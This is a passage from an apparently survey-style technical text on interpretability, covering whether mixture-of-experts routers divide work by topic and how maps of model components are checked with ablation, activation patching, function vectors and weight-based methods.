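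If this is right, "sycophancy" is too coarse a category for a census. The battery would need separate contrasts for detecting that the user is wrong and for deciding whether to say so. Pandey's results on two Llama models suggest that later training can greatly change the decision while the heads involved in detecting the error stay mostly the same.

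## Do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model divide work by topic?

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router selects a few of a layer's feed-forward blocks, called experts, to process each token. The main purpose is to save computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 47 billion parameters that uses only 13 billion of them on any one token. The word "expert" suggests that one block might handle biology and another law, and many researchers have looked for such a division.

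### A record that comes free with every run

The router multiplies a token's activation $x$ by a learned matrix $W$, which gives one score per expert. Mixtral keeps the two highest of eight scores, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and sums the weighted outputs of those two experts:

$$g = \text{softmax}(\text{TopK}(xW)), \qquad y = \sum_{i} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

TopK sets every score outside the top k to minus infinity, so those experts get a weight of zero and the model doesn't run them for that token. Many newer models have more, smaller experts. For example, gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

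This design is well suited to a census because researchers can fill in the table just by saving the router's choices, without probes or ablations. Mixtral makes 64 of these choices for every token, two in each of its 32 layers.

The router's choices are still only correlational evidence. The router can pick an expert that then adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) scores an expert's activity by $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, the length of the vector it adds. The router can also choose badly. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's choices with other sets of experts of the same size in four models, and consistently found sets that predicted the next token better on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. Even a well-chosen expert may be replaceable, which only an ablation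 can show.

### Busy experts and selective experts

Routing counts also need a baseline. In a hypothetical example, a layer has 64 experts and uses 8 per token, and legal text makes up 5 percent of the corpus.

| Expert | Share of legal tokens it handles | Share of all tokens it handles | Ratio | Legal text as a share of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 1.03 | 5.2% |
| B | 12% | 3% | 4.0 | 20% |
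| C | 6% | 12% | 0.5 | 2.5% |

Expert A handles the most legal text, but only because it handles most text of any kind. The router selects Expert B four times as often for legal tokens as for tokens in general. Yet four-fifths of B's tokens come from other text, so calling it "the legal expert" would also be misleading.

Experts like A are common. In the preprint *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark into nine domains and listed the experts with the highest average routing weight in each. In three models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, the lists for different domains had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87. In OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts, that means two domains typically shared seven or all eight of their top experts, whereas two random lists would share one on average.

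Wang, Xu and colleagues call this group a "standing committee" and report that the less busy experts handle domain-specific knowledge. Their lists would include expert A and miss expert B, so the high overlap doesn't rule out selective experts. The method also reads the router at the last token by default, and in multiple-choice questions that token may be much the same whatever the subject.

### Mixtral in 2024

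The best-known evidence against division by topic comes from an early study by Jiang and colleagues. They counted how many tokens each Mixtral expert received from different parts of a large text collection, at the first, middle and last layers. Each expert's share of tokens was very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only slightly.

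The form of the text seemed to matter more than its topic. The router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and it always sent indentation to the same ones. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. At layer 15, between 24 and 28 percent of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. A census that treats tokens from one document as independent observations will therefore overstate its precision.

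Mixtral may be unusual. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests that a few large experts have to cover more varied work than many small ones. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) instead suspect that the cause is "sparse upcycling", in which developers copy the blocks of an ordinary model to make the experts, then continue training.

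### Different text, different meanings

Later evidence shows that routing does vary with content. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 passages of mathematics in five models. Passages with similar activations used similar experts, and passages from the same source had more similar activations than passages from different sources. This explains how text from different domains can activate different subsets of experts without the router explicitly representing domains.

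Mathematics also has its own symbols and vocabulary, so this comparison has the topic confound in its plainest form. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, dealt with vocabulary by holding the word fixed. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In some pairs the word has the same sense, and in others it doesn't. Their score corrects for chance:

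$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of experts that both sentences use, $k$ is the number active per token, and $N$ is the total. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 routed experts, so two sentences would share 0.25 experts on average by chance. If they share five, the score is 4.75/7.75, or about 0.61.

In all six models, overlap was higher when the word had the same sense (p < 0.001), and the difference was largest in the middle layers. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense may also have more similar subjects, so Olson and colleagues ran a second test that kept the sentence and changed the word. Replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserved more of the routing than replacing it with "notable". The tests are good evidence that meaning affects routing, but the effect is small, a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete overlap.

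### Closing brackets

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are neither broad topic specialists nor simple processors of grammar. For each expert in selected layers of three models, they collected the 20 passages where it added the longest vector to the residual stream, along with the words it promoted there. A language model then used this evidence to write a one-sentence description of each expert. One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in layer 1 completes the names of chemicals. Some experts look like topic specialists, including one for patents and legal citations.

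A second language model used each expert's description to predict which passages activated that expert. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of passages flagged as active that really were active with the share of active passages that were flagged. Each expert was active in half the passages, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67.

The team also wrote new sentences from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts and checked whether each expert promoted the expected word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so almost any expert the router picks will be in the top eight unless it makes the word less likely. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time, but an average expert is left out for 87.5 percent of tokens anyway. The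 test therefore shows that the descriptions predict routing well above chance, but it is much weaker evidence about the expert's effect on the output.

For a measure that doesn't rely on descriptions, Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They compared the clusters an expert promotes, $P$, with the average for its layer, $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

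$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the team takes as proof that the experts handle narrow tasks. But merging categories can never increase the KL divergence, so finer clusters will tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do.

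### Preprocessor directives and spices

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features. They give two reasons. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

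To test the idea, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were assigned at random, they would occupy about

$$50\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6$$

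clusters. The averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, measured in one late layer of each. So experts are more coherent than random collections but far from single-domain. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

The features also produced better descriptions. On a stricter test in which only 15 percent of passages were positive, descriptions based on features scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of each expert's most frequent tokens. *RouterInterp* reports the advantage for gpt-oss-20b as about 65 percent in its current version and 57 percent in its abstract on the ICML website. A score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained, although always answering "active" would score only 0.26.

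Lasy and colleagues distinguish between experts that take part in a behaviour and experts that specialise in it. Other researchers have switched refusals on and off by activating or deactivating a small set of experts. This shows that those experts take part in refusing, but they may also do many other things, just as expert B mostly handles text that isn't legal.

### Routing during the prompt and during the reply

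Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are more pessimistic about describing experts at all. The router is a linear map, so for two activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ and a router matrix $R$,

$$\lVert R h_i - R h_j \rVert \le \lVert R \rVert\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

Similar activations therefore get similar scores. They conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of a model's hidden states (its internal activations), which remains an open problem. It may be harder, because very different activations can get similar scores if they differ only in directions that don't affect the scores. Their conclusion seems right for a complete explanation, but a partial one can still be useful, as the feature-based descriptions show.

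One experiment took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, ran them through three mixture-of-experts models, and compared the experts that handled 80 percent of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60 percent of these experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. So which model wrote a solution affected routing about as much as which problem it solved. Because all the problems were mathematical, this is weak evidence about whether experts divide work by broad topic.

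In a second experiment, the late layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon while the model read them. Once the model started answering the question, its routing diverged from that of the passage. A model refuses or flatters in its reply, so a census that records routing only for the prompt could miss the experts involved. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found nothing comparable in an ERNIE model that does not write out its reasoning.

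### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, a preprint, separate the experts that a domain uses from the experts that affect the output. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on emotion labelling, MMLU and school mathematics. The score for a domain expert combines how often the router picks expert $i$ on domain $D$, written $A_i$, with how certain it is when it does:

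$$S_i(D) = \big(1 - H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D), \qquad H_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[-p_i(x)\log p_i(x)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the expert's routing weight and $H_i$ is an entropy, which is low when routing is certain. The team identified driver experts by changing an expert's routing score by a fixed amount and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, as $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_i)$, where $P$ and $Q_i$ are the predictions before and after the change. The driver experts had the most influence in the middle layers.

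The second measure is an intervention, but the first has no baseline. In the invented example, if $H$ is 0.3 for both experts, expert A scores 0.42 on legal text and expert B scores 0.084, even though only B is selective for legal text.

Hu and colleagues say that some experts may be both domain experts and driver experts, but they don't give a figure for the overlap. They report that increasing the routing weights of domain experts raised accuracy by 2.08 percent on average, and that doing the same for driver experts raised it by 3.00 percent. A simple average of the accuracies in their tables gives smaller gains of about 1.5 and 2.0 percentage points.

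The tables also probably contain an error. For mathematics, increasing the weights of domain experts gave the same accuracy as increasing the weights of driver experts in all three models, to four decimal places. The two sets of experts can't be the same, since decreasing their weights gave different results (0.781 and 0.752 in Mixtral). The paper doesn't report the effect of increasing the weights of random experts, so the gains are weak evidence that these particular experts matter.

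### Disagreements about facts and about units

Some of the conflict arises because studies use units of different sizes. The "standing committee" is a group of frequently used experts, while claims about domains usually concern less used ones, so both findings can be true of the same model. The dispute over whether an expert handles a narrow task or a set of unrelated features also depends partly on the unit. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, Python and legal citations does one job if jobs are counted by operation, and three if they are counted by kind of text. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the processing they need.

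Experiments can test whether one short description covers most of what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the passages where each expert was most active, which may be unrepresentative. When Lasy and colleagues ran that method on OLMoE under their stricter test, it scored 0.31, and 19 percent of the experts scored zero because their descriptions were too narrow. Scoring both kinds of description on a random sample of each expert's tokens would be a fairer comparison.

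Researchers also disagree about whether experts specialize by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 developers as finding that different domains use markedly different experts. Lasy and colleagues, who also studied OLMoE, report that experts received text from each part of a large collection in nearly the same proportions as in the whole collection. The two claims may rest on different texts and measures. OLMoE's weights are public, so anyone could apply both measures to the same text.

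## How is a map checked against mechanistic evidence?

A census score shows that a component is active during a behaviour, or that the behaviour gets worse without it, but not what the component does. To find that out, researchers run more demanding interventions on a few high-scoring components, or compare the map with a part of a model they already understand.

### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four properties that papers often treat as one.

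| Property | Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the component | The behaviour, as measured, depends on it |
| Decodability | Train a linear probe on its activation | The information is there to read, whether or not the model uses it |
| Same-prompt repair | Remove the component, then restore its normal activation at some tokens only | The component's contribution matters at those tokens |
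| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy its activation into a prompt that asks for something else | The component carries the request in a form that works in a new context |

Suppose a model needs a certain head for subtraction. The head might carry the instruction to subtract, keep track of which numbers are in the prompt, or only make numbers more likely when the model writes its answer. Removing the head would impair subtraction in all three cases. If restoring it only at the prompt's tokens repairs the damage, the last explanation becomes unlikely. Transferring the head's activation into an addition prompt can separate the other two, because the model should then subtract if the head carries the instruction.

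How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Evidence that certain attention heads are necessary for a behaviour is enough for an auditor who wants a list of heads to check again after retraining, but it is not enough to call one of them "the subtraction head".

### Activation patching step by step

Repair and transfer both use activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

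1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the rest of the model continue from there, and read the answer.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Most patches only shift the probabilities, so researchers usually report the size of the shift. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a version called Causal Tracing. It adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, so that the model can no longer identify it, and then copies clean activations back in:

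$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right answer. For a sentence about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If a patch raised it to 0.30 (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.299/0.922, or about 0.32. Hase and colleagues usually restored five neighbouring layers at once, so their scores describe bands of layers.

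Patching one token can also miss information that the model holds at another. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched one film review into another that differed by one adjective and one verb. In an early layer, patching either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

### Tasks that do transfer

Some activations carry a task from one prompt to another. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), researchers gave a model a few worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and found that a small number of attention heads pass on a compact representation of the task. The sum of those heads' outputs is called a function vector. When the researchers added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, or on ordinary prose, the model still performed the task.

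Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find these heads with the same patching method. For each task, they average a head's activation over normal prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything, and patch the average in. The head's score is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

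$$\text{score}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; o_h := \bar{o}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $\bar{o}_h$ is the head's average activation on normal prompts. They averaged this over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each.

Whether a function vector transfers depends on where it is taken from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors came almost only from the colon token just before the answer. The same researchers could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 at all. A failed transfer may therefore be due to the choice of token or model.

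### Quirke's clock-arithmetic heads

Quirke applied all four tests to heads that an ablation screen had selected. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered five numerical categories (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times) and, for comparison, factual questions. Each category had 25 prompts with a fixed template.

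Quirke kept the five most selective heads for each of the 18 combinations of three models and six categories. In 13 combinations the five heads were cleanly selective, in two they also did broader damage, and in three they failed. The line between "clean" and "broad" is hard to reconstruct from the figures. Quirke counts Llama's clock-time heads as clean, although they did 60 percent as much damage to another category as to their own, but counts Mistral's heads for properties of numbers as broad at 44 percent.

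Selectivity also depended on the measure. Removing Qwen's arithmetic heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.364 on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 in other categories. But when Quirke had the model write out its answers, the same ablation spoiled 10 percent of the arithmetic answers and 17.5 percent of the answers in another category.

Classifiers that predicted a prompt's category from the selected heads were right 76 to 93 percent of the time across the three models. Classifiers using random heads from the same layers did as well or better, so being able to predict the category from a head was not evidence that the head mattered.

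For clock arithmetic in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to less than a sixth of its normal value. The largest fall in any other category was 0.486. Quirke then removed the leading head alone and restored it at some positions. Restoring it while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage, compared with only 6 percent when it was restored while the model produced the answer. At this stage of testing, the head had been found necessary, the category was readable, and the head seemed to act before the model began to answer.

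For the transfer test, Quirke took the head's activation on a prompt that adds hours and copied it into a matched prompt that subtracts them. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209. Without a control, this rise would suggest that the head carries the instruction to add.

The control used two prompts for the same operation, with different wording or content, so the patch couldn't change the operation. The source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338, slightly more than before, and answers in an impossible format also became more likely. The head was therefore moving broad information about the source prompt, and nothing specific to addition. It is also in the model's first layer, where a head can only mix information about individual tokens, so a finished instruction would be surprising there.

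A second control patches between prompts that require different operations but have the same answer. If this patch has as much effect as the main one, the main effect doesn't show that patching transferred the operation. In Mistral, patching the five heads for comparing numbers lowered the share of correct answers from 73 to 64.5 percent. In the same-answer control, the share fell from 72.5 to 60 percent, so the patch probably did little more than disturb the model.

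Quirke's main table lists eight heads or sets of heads whose damage could be repaired at the prompt, but none of them transferred an operation. Two Llama heads for comparing numbers looked the most promising because restoring them repaired 95 and 104 percent of the damage. But patching them into a prompt with the opposite request changed the log-probability of the source answer by −0.21 and −0.02.

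Some of these failures are less surprising than they look, because there is little reason to expect a head to transfer an operation that a classifier can't read from it. Mistral's leading head for comparing numbers counted as readable because a classifier could tell that the prompt was a comparison, but the classifier identified which comparison (largest, smallest and so on) only 4 percent of the time. For Mistral's leading date head the figure was 56 percent, but the published list of prompts has only two kinds of date question.

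### Could the test have found a transferable state?

A negative result means little if the test would have missed a positive one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. The first inserted a function vector for comparing numbers into Qwen. On prompts that did not specify the task, the vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. On prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, it never succeeded. In all the transfer tests on heads, the patch also had to override a request in the prompt, so this control does not establish that those tests could have succeeded.

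The second control was a transformer with two layers of four heads, trained to add and subtract single digits and keep only the last digit of the result. All three training runs learned both operations perfectly, but only one developed a strong, compact signal for the operation at the token that names it. In that run, Quirke's intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random change of the same size reached 0.33. The method can therefore override an instruction when such a signal exists. The other two runs suggest that a transformer can do the task without one.

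Quirke also tried a direction in the residual stream instead of a head. In Qwen, the activations for $(a+b) \times c$ and $(a-b) \times c$ were clearly different. But adding the direction that separated them produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 10.9 percent.

The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. It tested attention heads, one at a time or in small groups, but not feed-forward blocks. The results for heads are mostly point estimates without confidence intervals. Quirke therefore claims that a component can have some of the four properties without the others, but does not claim that these models lack transferable states. A census can apply this in its labels by describing the Qwen head as "needed for clock arithmetic" rather than "adds hours".

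### Two tests, two lists of heads

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the choice of test can change which heads a researcher selects. They tested seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: English examples, examples in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They ran four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 1,050 prompts.

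One ranking used patching, as was done for function vectors. The other ranked heads by how consistently they represent a relation across formats. For each head, the team computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then measured how closely these similarities matched an ideal matrix, with 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for the rest. The table shows how many heads the two lists have in common, and its last column gives the overlap expected between two random lists.

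| Model | Shared in the top 20 | Shared in the top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The longer lists overlap several times more than random lists would, so the two properties are related. But if a census kept only the top 20 heads, the two scores would produce almost entirely different maps.

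The patching heads had the largest effect on a task, but the activations of the similarity heads carried over better to new settings. The team gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended with a word such as "salty". The vector from the patching heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it was taken from English examples. When it was taken from French examples it made French words more likely, and when it was taken from multiple-choice questions it made an opening bracket more likely. The vector from the similarity heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the same three sources. Across the whole study, its effects were usually smaller but depended less on the format of the examples.

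The split is less sharp on another task. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers removed heads in the order of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads. Removing heads by the patching ranking lowered accuracy the most, by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal. The extra drop reached 20.7 points for the similarity ranking, so heads that represent the pattern consistently do matter for completing it. It reached 12.8 points for a ranking by resemblance to human brain activity.

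Pinier and colleagues also found a group they call novelty heads, which attend to whichever symbol appears only once. A census of attention patterns would classify these as specialists in spotting the odd one out. But removing 800 of them only lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50 percent. Novelty heads apparently include few of the heads that the task depends on, while a random sample of that size will include some.

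### Recovering a mechanism that is already known

If researchers already know how a model performs some task, they can run the census on that task and check whether it finds the known components. The usual choice is the sentence about Mary and John, which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the circuit, and Makelov and colleagues summarise it. The model has to detect the repeated name (John) and predict the other one. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to ignore either the first or the second name. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read this signal, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

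This is a hard test for any single score. Direct logit attribution should find the name movers but give low scores to the four earlier heads, which affect the output through the name movers. Removing heads one at a time should find the earlier heads but may underrate the name movers, because the model has backups for them. If a census misses either group, the same gap would also affect its columns for refusal or flattery. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since the model is small and the task has a one-word answer.

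Induction heads can be used to check a map of almost any model, because a simple test identifies them. The researcher feeds the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice. At position $i$ in the second copy, an induction head attends to position $i - n + 1$, the token that followed the current one in the first copy. In "A B C D A B C D", it attends from the second B (position 6) to the C at position 3. Heads that put most of their attention there are induction heads, and a census with a column for repeating text should rank them highly in that column. The column needs a narrow definition because Yin and Steinhardt distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads, and both can help a model learn from examples. A column called "learning from examples" could therefore pick up either.

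With a purpose-built model, the researcher knows the whole mechanism, including which components play no part in it, and so can count false alarms as well as misses. The two-rule transformers that Makou and colleagues trained are one example. However, training alone does not guarantee a known mechanism, as Quirke's three runs show.

Standard benchmarks compare methods on shared tasks. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, several of them, including the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025), rank localisation methods by how strongly or how often an intervention produces the intended answer. Such a ranking could help a researcher choose a method for a census, but it doesn't validate the map that the method then produces of another model.

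Attribution graphs can check a map one prompt at a time. A researcher could build graphs for several refused requests, add up the influence of the features in each layer, and see whether the most influential layers are those the census ranks highly for refusal. The graphs also show routes between components, which a census table leaves out. But they describe a simplified copy of the model, in which learned features stand in for the feed-forward blocks, and Birardi's replacement scores show that some of the influence bypasses those features. The usual construction also fixes each head's attention to what it was in the original run, so a graph cannot show why a head attended where it did. Because the graph and the census are both estimates, an ablation still has to confirm the result even when they agree.

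### Reading heads from their weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid prompts altogether. Their method, MAPS, multiplies three sets of weights for each head:

$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

$E$ contains the vectors that the model assigns to input tokens, $W_{VO}$ is the transformation that the head applies to whatever it attends to, and $U$ contains the vectors that score output tokens. Each entry $M_{s,t}$ estimates how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. To test a head for a relation $R$, such as country to capital, they take a list $D_R$ of known pairs and count how often the right target is among the head's top $k$ tokens:

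$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\right]$$

A head counts as implementing the relation if $\phi_R$ is at least 15 percent. For GPT-2 XL, which has 43 usable country-capital pairs, that means at least seven correct pairs. This threshold is low, but few heads pass it by chance. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' weights with random numbers of a similar size, only 5 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads passed for any of the 20 relations, compared with 250 with their original weights. In the five other models, no random head passed.

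They then compared the scores, $\phi_R$, with the heads' behaviour when the model runs. On prompts like "This is a document about England", they checked whether each head's output favoured the related word. In Llama-3.1-8B, when each head attended only to the word in question, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. It was lower for a few, such as products and their makers (0.44). When the heads attended normally, the correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.37, probably because some heads behave differently depending on the context.

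Ablation supported the map as well. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-12B for three of the relations.

| Relation | Intact | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

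These are large effects, but the ablations removed up to 150 of the model's 1,440 heads, far more than Quirke's five. Elhelo and Geva also limited the other tasks to those for which fewer than 15 percent of the target relation's heads were relevant. Without that restriction, the ablation might look less selective.

MAPS also recovered the known name-mover heads and name-suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small, and a set of heads for capitals in GPT-2 Medium. It found 25 more heads in GPT-2 Small and 46 more in GPT-2 Medium that appear to do similar work. These could be false positives or heads that serve other tasks, and the known circuits aren't enough to tell which.

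A second version of the method starts from a head and tries to identify what it does. It lists the tokens that the head transforms most, along with the words it maps them to, and asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found one in 62 percent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. People checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o 80 percent of the time about whether there was a pattern.

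Unlike the other methods here, MAPS scores heads without using prompts, so it can't inherit a confound between topic and behaviour from the census's prompts. If a census and MAPS both select a head for naming capitals, the wording of the prompts probably doesn't explain the result. But MAPS can only represent mappings from one token to another. No list of word pairs defines refusing, flattering or the other behaviours that matter most to auditors, so for these MAPS can at best confirm some of the vocabulary involved. It also ignores the weights that determine where a head attends.

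### When a patch creates the effect it measures

So far, patching has served as the stricter test. Makelov and colleagues found a way for it to go wrong when researchers patch only one direction inside a component. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero.

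An input of 1 gives the hidden activation $(1, 0, 1)$, and an input of 3 gives $(3, 0, 3)$. Patching the second activation into the first along the direction halfway between the first two neurons gives $(2, 1, 1)$, so the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$. This matches the output for an input of 3, even though the patch didn't change the third neuron, which normally carries the answer. The output changed because variation in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, activated the second, which is normally dormant.

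The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small on the sentence with Mary and John. The team trained two directions to reverse the signal about which name to ignore, one in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and one in the residual stream at the same depth. In the table, 100 percent means the patch removes the model's average preference for the right name, and higher values mean the patch reverses that preference.

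| What the patch replaces | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

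The third and sixth rows show the diagnostic test. The disconnected part can't affect the output by itself, so removing it should make little difference to the effect of a genuine direction. The direction in the residual stream passes this test, while the one in the feed-forward block loses most of its effect. Feed-forward blocks are especially prone to this failure because their inner activation here has 3,072 coordinates and their output only 768, so at least three-quarters of the inner dimensions have no effect on the output.

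*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that people would consider correct. It attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues partly accept the first point for their small network, because describing its hidden layer with different axes makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one. They argue that the distinction is less arbitrary in a real transformer, where such a change of axes would require mixing separate components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream.

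Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole, as long as the changes are small. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the effects in the feed-forward block added up this way, the rest of the block would contribute about −55 percent, since −8 − 46.7 = −54.7. This doesn't settle whether the direction was dormant or normally cancelled out by something else, but in either case the block doesn't contribute the 46.7 percent in normal operation.

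They attribute most of this excess to the training objective. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction to make the intended answer as likely as possible, which rewards large effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of the full replacement brought its effect close to that of the replacement, and this held across fourteen models. Benchmarks that rank methods by effect size may therefore favour methods that overshoot.

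Most censuses of heads avoid this problem because they patch or remove whole heads without training anything. A census of learned directions should report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, as an upper limit on what the network itself contributes there.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

If editing a layer changes a model's answer about a fact, many researchers take this as evidence that the layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they used Causal Tracing to estimate how much each layer mattered. They then used ROME, a method that makes a small change to one feed-forward block, to edit different layers so that the model would give a false answer, such as that Paris is in another country.

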